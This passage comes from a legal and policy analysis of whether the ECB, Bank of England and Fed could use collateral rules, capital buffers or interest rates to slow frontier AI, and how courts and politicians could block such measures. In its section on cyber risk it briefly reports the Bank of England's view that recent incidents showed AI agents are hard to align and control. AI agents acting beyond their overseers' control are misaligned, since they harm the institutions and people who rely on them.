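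The gap in data is the least serious. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the computing threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the ECB could identify which companies to treat differently. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can make a model more capable with better algorithms and no extra computation. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage whichever company emits it.

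Using financial risk to justify the measure is a bigger problem. The ECB could present its climate measures as protection against losses because policies to cut emissions might reduce the value of polluters' bonds. For AI, the connection is weaker and may even be reversed. The most advanced developer could be the most profitable and the safest borrower, while a company that has fallen behind may be the one that defaults.

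The lack of a policy to slow AI matters most to the ECB, which cannot make one itself. It matters less in Britain, where the government could add one to the MPC's remit with a few words in a letter, as it did with net zero.

### The same clauses could speed AI up

The texts would better support a measure meant to help AI companies. If the ECB wanted to encourage investment in data centres by applying smaller haircuts to their bonds, it could cite the Treaty's aim of technological advance, the Commission's capacity target and the money that the EU is already trying to raise. A future Governing Council could also add technological advance to the aims listed in its strategy statement.

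In Britain the FPC would not need a new clause, because investment and industrial strategy are already in part A of its letter. If the committee found that banks were holding more capital against data-centre loans than stability required, it would have a duty to consider a reduction. In his covering note, Healey also asked for a regulatory framework that supports investment "rather than unduly constrain[s]" it. The PRA's growth objective would also support a reduction.

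The legal limits would still apply. A policy to support data centres alone might be too specialised to count as "general" under Article 127, as might a policy to slow them. Price stability would also come first. When the heads of the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England discussed AI on a panel in Sintra, Portugal, they kept returning to the problem that the investment surge is inflationary in the near term, according to The Next Web (2026). A central bank that is raising interest rates to reduce inflation would have trouble explaining why it was making credit cheaper for investment that adds to it.

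The instruments are also harder to loosen than to tighten. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the ECB must lend against adequate collateral. It can justify a larger haircut as caution, but a haircut too low for the risk would expose it to losses and undermine its own rules. The FPC likewise cannot cut capital requirements below what it thinks financial stability requires.

So in 2026 a measure to speed up AI is easier to justify as supporting a policy goal, while a measure to slow it would face fewer objections about risk to the central bank or the financial system. A new government could reverse the policy goal much faster than it could change those risks. If one Chancellor established that the pace of frontier AI is a matter of economic policy, the next could send the same committees a remit letter with "slowing" changed to "accelerating". Data centres take years to build, so a developer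 deciding whether to start one would have to guess which letter would be in force when it opened.

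## Could such a measure rest on financial stability or price stability instead?

A central bank doesn't need a secondary objective to act on AI borrowing if that borrowing endangers banks, markets or price stability. Handling such risks is part of its ordinary work, so no government has to adopt a policy on AI first. The measure might look the same as one taken under a secondary objective, for example a higher capital requirement on loans to data centres. But its purpose would be to protect lenders, and slower AI development would be a side effect.

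The reason a central bank gives for a measure matters even to someone who only wants slower AI, because it affects how large the measure can be, which companies it can cover and how long it can last.

### How EU judges separate purpose from side effects

The Court of Justice developed the distinction in three cases that came out of the euro crisis. In each, it had to decide whether a measure was monetary policy, which belongs to the ECB, or economic policy, which mostly belongs to the member states.

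The first was *Pringle*, in 2012. Euro area governments had agreed to create the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund that lends to member states in financial trouble. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, argued that the fund intruded on the EU's exclusive power over monetary policy. The Court disagreed. As the legal blog EU Law Radar explains, the judges classed the fund's aim, stabilising the euro area as a whole, as economic policy. The fund might also make the currency more stable, but that indirect effect did not turn it into monetary policy.

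The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same reasoning in the other direction in *Peter Gauweiler and Others v Deutscher Bundestag* (2015). The case concerned the ECB's 2012 offer to buy the bonds of governments that had accepted the conditions of a rescue programme. The challengers saw this as economic policy. The Court looked mainly at the measure's objective and then at its instrument. The ECB's objective was to make its interest rate decisions work across the whole euro area again, after fears of a break-up had pushed up some countries' borrowing costs. Its instrument was buying bonds on the market, which the Treaties allowed it to do. The offer might also encourage governments to carry out their reforms, but the Court treated this as an indirect effect.

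*Weiss* (2018) dealt with a harder version of the problem, because the ECB knew in advance that its bond purchases would affect the wider economy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law could not bar the ECB altogether from measures whose economic effects were "foreseeable and knowingly accepted", because the ECB could not influence inflation without them.

None of the three cases was about bank supervision, so they apply to a capital requirement only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. A supervisor who thinks that data-centre loans could make a bank fail may raise the capital requirement on them, even if it knows that developers will build fewer data centres as a result.

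*Gauweiler* also supports a measure aimed at one industry. The ECB had offered to buy only certain countries' bonds, and the Court accepted this because the disruption came from those bonds. If the danger to banks comes from loans to data centres, a supervisor can presumably concentrate on those loans too. However, the Court allowed the ECB to carry out its programme only as far as price stability required.

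A weakness of this case law is that, if the objective decides what a measure is, a central bank might simply announce a lawful one. In *Gauweiler* the EU Court of Justice took the ECB's aim from the ECB's own press release, and Germany's Constitutional Court later complained that this approach let the ECB define its own mandate. But the Court of Justice also noted that the programme's design fitted the stated aim. The ECB would not buy a country's bonds merely because the country had met its reform conditions. It would buy only if its monetary policy was failing to reach parts of the euro area, and it had undertaken to stop once it had achieved its objectives.

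### What would give a pretext away?

In EU law, acting on a pretext is called misuse of powers. The Court annuls a measure if objective, relevant and consistent evidence shows that an institution adopted it solely or chiefly for a purpose other than the one the power was given for. English judges similarly ask whether a public body used a power for the purposes of the Act that granted it. A sound measure is therefore not unlawful merely because the supervisor is privately pleased that it will slow AI.

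Most of the evidence would be in the measure's design. Compare two rules that raise capital requirements by the same amount.

- **Rule A** covers loans to any data-centre owner whose debts and guarantees exceed six times its yearly earnings and who depends on one or two tenants. Staff have estimated what banks would lose if the tenants stopped paying, and have set the extra capital to cover it. The requirement falls if the owner pays down its debts.
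- **Rule B** covers loans to any company that trains models above a certain amount of computation. Staff have not estimated any losses. The rule applies to developers with almost no debt, and the requirement rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model.

Rule A may slow some AI projects, but it would apply equally to a heavily indebted data centre that stores hospital records. Rule B makes little sense as protection for banks, because a more capable model does not make its developer more likely to default.

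A real rule would probably fall between these two, and its history would then matter more. The stability purpose would be easier to believe if staff had worried about data-centre loans for a year before anyone asked the central bank to slow AI. It would be harder to believe if the governor had spent that year calling for a pause, or if the bank had ignored equally risky loans to other industries. In *Gauweiler* the Court also required the ECB to examine all the relevant elements carefully and impartially, and to give adequate reasons. A supervisor who chose the rule first and then looked for a financial risk to justify it would struggle to meet those requirements.

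### What the authorities found in 2026

Central banks raised many concerns about AI finance this year. The Fed's November stability report has a section on borrowing for data centres, which Lichtenberg notes the five previous editions lacked. The Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing now exceeds $1.1 trillion. Fed governor Michael Barr expects the debt of the seven largest AI firms to pass $800 billion before the end of the year, on top of $3 trillion or more in commitments not recorded as debt.

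The Fed also asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms about the main risks to the financial system. In the autumn, 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. The survey shows that opinion moved quickly, but it doesn't measure how likely a crash is.

Much of the concern is about connections between companies. Large technology firms sign leases and guarantees that help weaker companies borrow to build data centres. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report for Chinese readers, chipmakers guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller firms pledge as collateral, and often own shares in the same firms. If demand for AI falls short, a chipmaker could lose a customer, have to pay out on the guarantee and see its shares in that customer collapse at the same time.

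The Bank of England reached a similar view in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, where it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thinks the growth of this financing has made stress in one market more likely to spread to others. Morningstar reports the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. This is close to the sum of the Fed's two figures, although the two central banks did not count exactly the same companies. The Bank also expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027.

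Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble. Shareholders bore most of the losses in the dot-com crash, and the banking system survived. Debt makes the present boom more worrying. In The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB warns that the growing use of debt to build AI infrastructure could spread losses beyond the stock market. Competition from cheaper AI models is one thing that could disappoint investors. According to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), euro area investors are directly exposed through bonds that AI companies have issued in euros.

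This is good evidence of a risk to markets but weaker evidence for making banks hold more capital. The ECB does not consider banks materially exposed to a fall in AI-related asset prices, though they could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. The Fed considers the US banking system sound and resilient overall, and the Bank of England says much the same about British banks.

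International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) reports Fed officials' warning that existing data may not capture banks' indirect exposure to AI, data centres and private credit funds. For example, a bank may lend to a fund that lends to a data-centre developer, and report only a loan to a fund. But this gap is mainly a reason to collect better data. A supervisor could order banks to report these exposures now and decide on capital requirements later.

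None of the three central banks appears to have proposed a capital, collateral or lending rule aimed at AI. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that in early November the FPC kept its general capital buffer for banks at 2%, while warning that linked shocks had become more likely. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that later that month the Bank of England moved to lower banks' capital requirements, which could let them lend an extra £175 billion. The Bank can reasonably hold both positions, since most AI debt is outside British banks, but it would be awkward for it to argue soon afterwards that those banks urgently needed more capital because of AI.

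### Would slower AI make the financial system safer?

Central banks mostly worry that AI will disappoint investors, and slowing it could have that effect. The ECB says markets are vulnerable if news about the rate and form of AI adoption falls short of expectations. Share prices already reflect expectations of very high profits. If a major central bank announced plans to hold AI back, investors might sell at once and cause the crash the policy was meant to prevent.

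A small, gradual increase in capital requirements would be unlikely to do this. A measure strong enough to change the pace of AI might, and a body responsible for financial stability would have to weigh that danger before acting. Acting early, while companies are still deciding how much to borrow, would also be safer than acting after they have signed the contracts.

The pace of AI threatens the financial system more directly through cyberattacks. The Bank of England notes that frontier AI has kept improving since July, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, alone or in groups. It therefore considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easier to remove, according to Morningstar.

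On this argument, slower AI would be the means of protecting the financial system rather than just a side effect, because banks would have more time to repair their software before attackers got better tools. The FPC could make this argument without relying on the Chancellor's letter.

Making a British bank hold more capital against a data-centre loan would not stop a criminal from using a model trained in another country. Regulators can address the risk much better by requiring banks to fix vulnerabilities faster, test their backup systems and depend less on a single technology provider. As long as those requirements work, restricting lending to AI companies would probably go further than necessary.

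The FPC can make recommendations outside the Bank, so it could still advise ministers to slow frontier AI development to protect the financial system. Ministers could ignore the advice, and they would probably need a new law to follow it. Still, a formal warning from the FPC might influence a finance ministry more than another open letter would.

### Which EU powers could a supervisor use?

Under Article 127(5) TFEU, the ECB and the national central banks must contribute to the smooth conduct of other authorities' policies on bank supervision and financial stability. Like the secondary objective, this gives them a supporting role and does not let the ECB write its own rules for lending.

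Article 127(6) is more useful. It allows the Council, acting unanimously, to give the ECB specific tasks in supervising banks and other financial institutions, except insurers. The Council did so in a 2013 regulation, under which the ECB directly supervises the largest euro area banks. The regulation ties the ECB's supervisory tasks to the safety and soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system.

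Under Article 16 of that regulation, the ECB can require a bank to hold more capital than the normal minimum, reduce the risk in its activities or limit parts of its business. It could use any of these powers if, for example, a bank had lent far too much to two data-centre developers. But the ECB would have to find a problem at that particular bank, and could not order every bank to cut its AI lending just because the technology was moving too fast. Article 25 also requires the ECB to keep supervision separate from monetary policy, so it could not use a bank's capital requirement to make up for the weakness of its collateral rules.

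For a risk that affects many banks, the better tool is the systemic risk buffer, in Article 133 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive. It makes banks hold extra capital against risks to the financial system that other requirements do not cover. National authorities usually set it. The ECB can require a higher buffer than they have chosen, but not a lower one.

Since changes agreed in 2019, an authority can apply the buffer to one sector's loans instead of a bank's whole business. The Directive lists four broad groups of loans, divided by whether the borrower is a person or a company and whether the loan is secured on property. It also allows authorities to target subsets of these groups. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that helps to write banking rules, let authorities define a subset partly by the borrower's economic activity. The subset must matter to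 the financial system because of its size, riskiness or links to the rest of the system.

So the buffer can target loans to one industry. France has come closest to a measure that might suit AI. In 2023 it made its largest banks hold an extra 3% of capital against their biggest exposures to highly indebted French companies. It selected the companies by how much they owed and how easily they could pay the interest, regardless of what they produced. A buffer for data-centre debt could work the same way, and would then look a lot like Rule A.

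A buffer aimed at frontier developers would be harder to design. The EU's standard list of industries has a category for data processing and hosting, but none for frontier AI. The Directive also lets an authority target a subset of loans only if those loans are in its own country. An authority can apply a buffer to loans outside the EU, but on the Directive's wording it could not limit that buffer to American AI companies. Since most frontier developers are American, a French or German buffer would mainly affect data centres at home.

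Britain has similar limits. The FPC's sectoral tool covers data centres only as commercial property, and a measure for financial stability must also comply with the growth limit in section 9C. US supervisors likewise must show a financial risk before they restrict a bank.

### What would extra capital cost an AI developer?

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to a data-centre developer, with a risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 13%. If the supervisor raises the risk weight to 150%, the capital the bank needs rises from €130 million to €195 million. If shareholders expect a yearly return 8 percentage points higher than the interest the bank pays on its debt, the extra €65 million of capital costs the bank €5.2 million a year. To recover this, the bank would have to charge the developer about 0.52 percentage points more in interest.

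For a small developer that borrows almost everything, this could decide whether a project goes ahead. But suppose a large technology company funds a €10 billion campus with €6 billion of its own cash, €3 billion from selling bonds and €1 billion borrowed from the bank. The extra €5.2 million a year is about 0.05% of the cost of the campus, and the company could avoid it by using more cash or selling more bonds.

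The hyperscalers borrow much more than they used to, but they still have funding options that smaller developers lack. Higher capital requirements could therefore leave the richest companies with a larger share of the world's computing power without slowing them much.

Whether these numbers support the measure depends on its purpose. If the supervisor wants to protect the bank, the measure works even if the developer builds what it planned, because the bank has €65 million more to absorb losses. A small effect on AI also helps show that the measure is proportionate. If the supervisor wants to slow AI, the same small effect suggests that the measure is unsuitable, since it imposes costs on banks and borrowers and achieves little.

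The supervisor could demand a much larger increase in capital. Making the loan 5 percentage points more expensive would require an extra €625 million, for a total of €755 million and an implied risk weight of about 580%. Shareholders would then be funding three-quarters of the loan. That is hard to defend unless the supervisor thinks the bank could lose most of the money it lent, which would be a strange forecast for a loan to a profitable AI company.

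At that price, the developer would borrow from someone else, probably a private credit fund or an insurer. The ECB already sees greater weaknesses in parts of the non-bank sector than in banks. A capital requirement high enough to drive AI loans out of banks could therefore make the financial system less safe, which would undermine the supervisor's justification for imposing it.

An EU authority that used the systemic risk buffer would also face a procedural limit. To add €65 million to the capital required for this loan at the original risk weight, it would need a buffer of 6.5%, more than twice the French rate. Any buffer above 5% would need prior authorisation from the European Commission, which is currently trying to triple Europe's data-centre capacity.

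### Could AI investment justify higher interest rates?

An investment boom can raise inflation because the spending comes before any gain in productivity. Building data centres, for example, increases demand for electricians, transformers and power straight away. If this pushes inflation above target, a central bank can raise interest rates under its primary objective, whether or not the boom is in AI.

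A boom can also raise the interest rate needed to keep the economy steady. The Bank of England thinks that demand for capital from AI investment may be pushing up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates around the world. If the steady rate rose from 3% to 3.5%, a central bank that stayed at 3% would be stimulating the economy without having decided to. Raising its rate to 3.5% would only remove that stimulus.

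However, the ECB and the Bank of England both blame this year's inflation mainly on energy prices, so neither could easily present AI as the reason for most of its rate rises.

Central banks also cannot use interest rates to target AI specifically. Higher rates first discourage the projects with the lowest expected returns. If the cost of borrowing rises from 5% to 7%, a shopkeeper who expects a refit to earn 6% will cancel it, but a developer who expects a data centre to earn 15% will still go ahead. To stop the data centre, the central bank would have to raise rates so far that it also stopped a great deal of house building and ordinary business investment. Inflation would probably fall below target well before rates got that high, and the central bank's primary objective would then require it to cut them.

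### Where the justification runs out

A stability measure can be only as strict as the underlying risk justifies. Once banks hold enough capital to survive the default of their AI borrowers, a supervisor has no reason to require more, even if AI is developing faster than ever. The rules on the systemic risk buffer reflect this limit by requiring national authorities to review each buffer at least every two years.

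Financial risk and the pace of AI can also move in opposite directions. If a developer sells €20 billion of new shares, repays its bank loans and spends the rest on training larger models, its shareholders then carry most of the risk and the banks are safer. The supervisor should then relax the requirement, even though someone worried about the speed of AI would want to tighten it.

A financial crash would probably slow AI far more than any capital requirement. Investors would stop buying the bonds that fund AI, weaker developers would go bankrupt, and half-finished data centres might stand empty for years. But financial stability authorities exist to prevent such a crash. If they succeed, AI companies will find it easier to keep borrowing and building.

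## Who could block or overturn such a measure?

A company that paid more for credit because a central bank wanted to slow it down would have good reason to sue, and frontier AI developers can afford excellent lawyers. Their chances of winning would depend on how closely judges examine a central bank's decisions, which varies between the three systems and between monetary policy and bank supervision. Politicians could undo some measures without going to court.

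### Who could take the ECB to court?

Under Article 263 TFEU, member states, the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to annul an ECB act. They have two months to do so and don't have to show that the act affects them. The Commission might well challenge a measure that undermined its plans for data centres.

To challenge an ECB act in court, a private company must show, at a minimum, that the act concerns it directly. This could be difficult for an AI developer. If the ECB lent less against the developer's bonds, the rule would apply to the banks that pledge those bonds, and it would affect the developer only through the higher interest rate that investors wanted.

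The developer could instead sue in a national court and ask it to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Gauweiler*, the Court accepted such a reference from Germany, even though the ECB had only announced its bond-buying programme in a press release and had not yet bought any bonds. National procedural rules can still defeat a claim, as ClientEarth found in Belgium.

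### How closely do EU judges look?

The Court of Justice gives the ECB broad discretion because monetary policy involves forecasts and technical choices. To review proportionality, the Court asks whether a measure suits its aim, whether it goes further than necessary and whether its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. The Court intervenes only if the ECB has made a manifest error on one of these points, which a challenger cannot show merely by citing economists who disagree.

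The Court is equally cautious about whether a measure counts as monetary policy. *The ECB's public sector securities purchase programmes* (Amtenbrink, 2025) describes an "arbitrariness test", which the ECB fails only if it openly pursues objectives unconnected with monetary policy or uses instruments that its Statute does not provide.

A measure openly aimed at slowing AI is one of the few that might fail even this test. If the ECB announced that it was cutting the collateral value of certain bonds to slow frontier AI, it would be stating a non-monetary objective. It could reply that the Treaty also requires it to support general economic policies. But the Court mentioned that duty in *Gauweiler* only to explain why a useful side effect did not turn a monetary measure into economic policy.

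The ECB must give reasons clear enough for the people affected to understand its decision and for the Court to review it, but the reasons need not cover every relevant fact.

The Court reviews decisions more strictly in other fields. In competition cases, it checks whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether that evidence supports the Commission's conclusions. Amtenbrink doubts that the ECB deserves more lenient review, partly because of its weaker democratic legitimacy. If the Court applied the stricter standard to a haircut on AI bonds, it would want evidence that the haircut slowed AI developers, which the ECB would struggle to provide for a haircut as small as the climate factor.

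Courts already review bank supervision more closely. *Intensity of Judicial Review of the European Central Banks's Supervisory Decisions* (2019) reports that EU judges have gradually become less deferential to administrators, although they still avoid substituting their own assessment. In 2018, for example, the EU's General Court annulled ECB decisions on how several large French banks had to count certain savings deposits towards their leverage ratios. It found that the ECB had not properly examined the deposits' features. A bank that had to hold more capital against AI loans could challenge the requirement on the same ground.

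### What the German Constitutional Court found missing

Germany's highest court has been much tougher on the ECB. Its judgment of 5 May 2020 concerned the public sector purchase programme (PSPP), under which the ECB and the national central banks had bought almost €2.1 trillion of bonds, mostly government bonds, from investors by November 2019. The complainants relied on their right to vote, because a vote for the German parliament, the Bundestag, is worth less if an EU institution takes over powers that Germany never gave it.

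The Court of Justice had already upheld the programme in *Weiss*. The German judges refused to follow that ruling because they considered its reasoning on proportionality incomprehensible. This was the first time they had declared a judgment of the Court of Justice inapplicable in Germany, according to EU Law Live's *PSPP*.

Their main objection concerned what the ECB had left out, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains. The ECB had stated that inflation was below target and that no milder measure would work. It had not forecast the programme's effects on the wider economy, or assessed whether they were proportionate to the expected benefit for inflation. The judges listed several such effects:

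- cheaper borrowing for governments
- healthier balance sheets for banks that sold risky bonds
- losses for savers
- the survival of companies that would otherwise have failed

The judges held that the ECB had exceeded its powers because they saw no evidence that it had weighed these effects. They left open whether a properly reasoned programme would be lawful. They also criticised the manifest-error standard, which they thought let the ECB gradually expand its powers.

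The judges gave the ECB three months to show that the programme was proportionate. Otherwise Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part. The ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits at its meeting in early June, and the Bundesbank passed ECB documents, some of them classified, to the finance ministry. On 2 July the Bundestag declared itself satisfied. Some of the complainants disagreed and applied to have the judgment enforced, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their applications in April 2021 (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021).

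The Bundesbank never had to leave the programme, but the Commission then opened proceedings against Germany for disregarding the Court of Justice. According to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB 'quantitative easing'*, the Commission closed them that December after Germany made what the Commission called "very strong" commitments to the primacy of EU law.

The ECB needed only a month to produce the missing assessment, so it could presumably write one for a measure aimed at AI. It would have to estimate the effects on developers, construction firms, investors and the productivity of other industries. Justifying those effects would be harder, because the German judges wanted the ECB to weigh economic side effects against a benefit for its inflation goal, and a measure to slow AI might have none. The ECB could instead count its support for an EU policy as the benefit, but no court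 has decided whether it may.

A German challenge would also face a high threshold, because the judges act only when an EU institution exceeds its powers in a way that is manifest and structurally significant. They found that a €2 trillion programme affecting nearly every citizen met that standard, but a 5% haircut on a few companies' bonds probably would not. Amtenbrink also disputes the judgment's legal basis, arguing that proportionality limits how an EU institution uses a power and cannot be used to decide whether the institution has that power.

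### Improper purpose in English law

In England, anyone with a sufficient interest in a decision can ask the High Court to review it, normally within three months. A judge must first give permission. AI developers, data-centre owners and the banks that lend to them would probably all have a sufficient interest.

Challengers would most likely argue that the Bank had used its powers for an improper purpose. The leading case is *Padfield* (1968). Dairy farmers had complained about the price that the Milk Marketing Board paid them, and the minister refused to send their complaint to a committee. The Act appeared to leave the choice to him. The House of Lords held that he could use his discretion only to promote the policy of the Act, and that he had acted unlawfully.

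A more recent case, closer to AI, concerned ministers' power to issue guidance on how local authorities run their pension funds. Ministers had used it to tell the funds not to pursue investment policies that conflicted with UK foreign or defence policy. In *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the ministers by three to two. Lord Wilson, who wrote the main judgment, thought ministers could tell the funds how to approach ethical investment but not which investments to avoid. The two dissenting judges thought ministers could use the power to serve the wider public interest.

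The PRA would be in a similar position if it raised capital requirements to slow AI. Parliament gave it that power to keep banks and insurers safe, and a judge could fairly say that the PRA was using it to pursue a different policy.

The FPC would have a better defence, because Parliament told it to support the government's economic policy. A challenger would have to argue that slowing AI is not economic policy, or that the FPC had chosen a tool that Parliament meant only for protecting the financial system.

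Judges are reluctant to read other public goals into financial law. In 2023 ClientEarth challenged the FCA's approval of an oil and gas company's prospectus, the document that describes shares to investors. In *ClientEarth fails in request for judicial review*, Padmore and Anisman quote the judge's conclusion that the purpose of the prospectus rules "is not to protect or otherwise regulate the environment".

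### Could campaigners force the Treasury or the Bank to act?

A public body also acts unlawfully if it ignores something that the law requires it to consider. Campaigners used this argument in the High Court case *The Queen on the application of People and Planet v HM Treasury* (2009). After the 2008 crisis, the Treasury owned 70% of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) through a company called UK Financial Investments, which it told to manage the shares commercially. People and Planet wanted the Treasury to press RBS to stop lending to businesses that harmed the climate or human rights.

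Mr Justice Sales refused permission, so the case never reached a full hearing. No statute listed what the Treasury had to consider when it managed its shares, which left it with "a very wide discretion". Its officials had considered the environment and human rights anyway, and the judge declined to comb through their reasons for mistakes. He also accepted two of their arguments against intervening:

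- **Fairness between banks.** A special regime would have put RBS and Lloyds, in which the state also held a large stake, at a disadvantage. If the government wanted to use bank lending to protect the climate, it would do better to regulate the whole industry.
- **Directors' duties.** Company law requires directors to promote the success of the company for all its shareholders. If the Treasury pushed its climate policy on the board, the other shareholders might sue.

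The campaigners also relied on the Climate Change Act 2008, but the judge found that its broad duty to cut emissions did not entitle them to a different policy on bank shares. A group that wanted the Bank to slow AI would have even less to rely on, because no British statute sets a target for the pace of AI.

The judgment does not show that a greener policy would have been unlawful. The judge described the directors' duties as a good reason against intervening, not as an absolute bar, so a Treasury that had chosen to press RBS might have won too. (He later joined the Supreme Court and, as Lord Sales, was one of the two dissenters in the pensions case.)

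An AI developer suing the Bank would have more possible grounds for challenge than People and Planet did. The Bank's committees work under detailed statutes, so the developer could check whether the FPC had weighed the burden against the benefit, or whether the PRA had considered economic growth.

### How much do English judges defer to experts?

Courts defer a lot to regulators on questions of judgment. In 2022 a group of MPs and peers challenged the FCA's refusal to act on a compensation scheme that excluded customers it classed as too sophisticated. The High Court declined to interfere in 2025, and Freshfields' *The High Court affirms the FCA's wide discretion* calls the ruling "particularly emphatic" about the regulator's freedom.

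Broadly worded powers can also support strong measures. In January 2026 the High Court ruled on claims by Visa, Mastercard and Revolut against the Payment Systems Regulator. Mondaq's *Are express statutory powers needed for a regulator* concludes from the ruling that judges start from a statute's literal meaning, so a company will struggle to persuade them that general words contain an unstated limit.

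The FPC could therefore expect a lot of latitude from the courts on a forecast of how a capital requirement would affect lending. But judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so they would not defer to the committee or the Chancellor on whether "economic policy" covers preventing an AI catastrophe.

### American courts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside a Fed rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the Fed's authority. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The major questions doctrine also requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, which would almost certainly include a deliberate attempt to slow AI.

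### Why supervisory pressure is harder to challenge

A formal rule gives a challenger a published text, a date and usually a statement of reasons. Supervisory pressure may leave none of these. For example, an examiner might ask a bank's managers in a private meeting why they have made so many data-centre loans, and the bank might then decide to make fewer. A developer whose application is declined as a result would have no way of knowing that the supervisor played any part.

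The bank does know, but it has to deal with the same supervisor next year, and US rules generally forbid it to disclose confidential supervisory information. Courts can also review only some official acts. Article 263 TFEU excludes recommendations and opinions, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a final agency action.

US regulators' guidance on lending to heavily indebted companies shows how long informal pressure can last. In 2013 the Fed and two other agencies warned banks that debts above six times a company's earnings raised concerns in most industries. Four years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this guidance was legally a rule that the agencies should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

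Companies can sometimes challenge such pressure in court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping it. But that case was about free speech, so an AI developer could use it only by showing that the supervisor was punishing the developer's views rather than slowing its research.

### What politicians could do

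Courts are only one of the checks on central banks. Mendes (2023), who compares how EU courts review monetary policy and bank supervision, argues that the law should also support accountability outside the courts.

Legislators in all three systems regularly question central bankers and make them explain their decisions in public, though a hearing cannot cancel a measure. If the Governor told MPs that a capital requirement was meant to slow AI, the developers' lawyers would quote the answer in court.

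Appointments are a slow way to overturn a measure. Members of the ECB's Executive Board serve for eight years and Fed governors for up to fourteen, so a new government inherits most of the people who adopted it. The Chancellor can change the Bank of England's committees somewhat faster, because their external members serve three-year terms.

The threat of a new law is more immediate in Britain and the United States, where a legislative majority that disliked an AI-slowing measure could remove the power used to adopt it. The ECB is better protected because the Court of Justice reads Article 130 TFEU as shielding it from all political pressure, and because the bank's objectives are set in the Treaties, which ordinary legislation cannot change.

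The ECB's instruments are less secure. Article 129 TFEU lets the European Parliament and the Council amend parts of the ECB's Statute through ordinary legislation, including the article on its market and credit operations. They could, for instance, try to stop the ECB from treating bonds differently according to the issuer's industry. The ECB would probably object that this interfered with its independence.

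### How quickly could each system change course?

| Step | Who must agree | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an AI clause from a UK remit letter | The Chancellor | Days |
| Revoke an FPC direction | The FPC | Weeks |
| Change the ECB's collateral rules | The ECB's Governing Council | Weeks to months |
| Repeal a Fed rule on bank capital | The Fed's Board, usually after public consultation | Months |
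| Narrow a central bank's powers by statute | Parliament in the UK; Congress and normally the President in the US | Months to years |
| Amend the ECB's Statute by ordinary EU legislation | The European Parliament and the Council | A year or more |
| Amend Article 127 TFEU | All 27 member states | Several years |

The Chancellor can act fastest, by issuing a new remit letter, but the letter would not cancel measures already in force. If the next Chancellor deleted the AI clause, the FPC would lose its duty to support slower AI, but its direction to the PRA would stand until the FPC revoked it. At its yearly review, the FPC would find it hard to justify keeping a direction whose only purpose was to slow AI. A direction based on financial stability would not depend on the letter, so it could outlast the clause.

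Litigation is much slower. The ECB adopted its public sector purchase programme in March 2015, and the German judges ruled more than five years later. In the British pensions case, the final judgment came over three and a half years after ministers issued the guidance, although the High Court had struck it down after just over nine months. A developer could ask a court to suspend a measure in the meantime, but EU judges rarely treat purely financial losses as serious enough to justify suspension.

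An unlawful measure could therefore raise borrowing costs for AI projects for several years before a court annulled it. By then, the companies the measure was meant to slow would probably have found other lenders. A smaller data-centre developer that could not find another lender might go out of business before winning its case.
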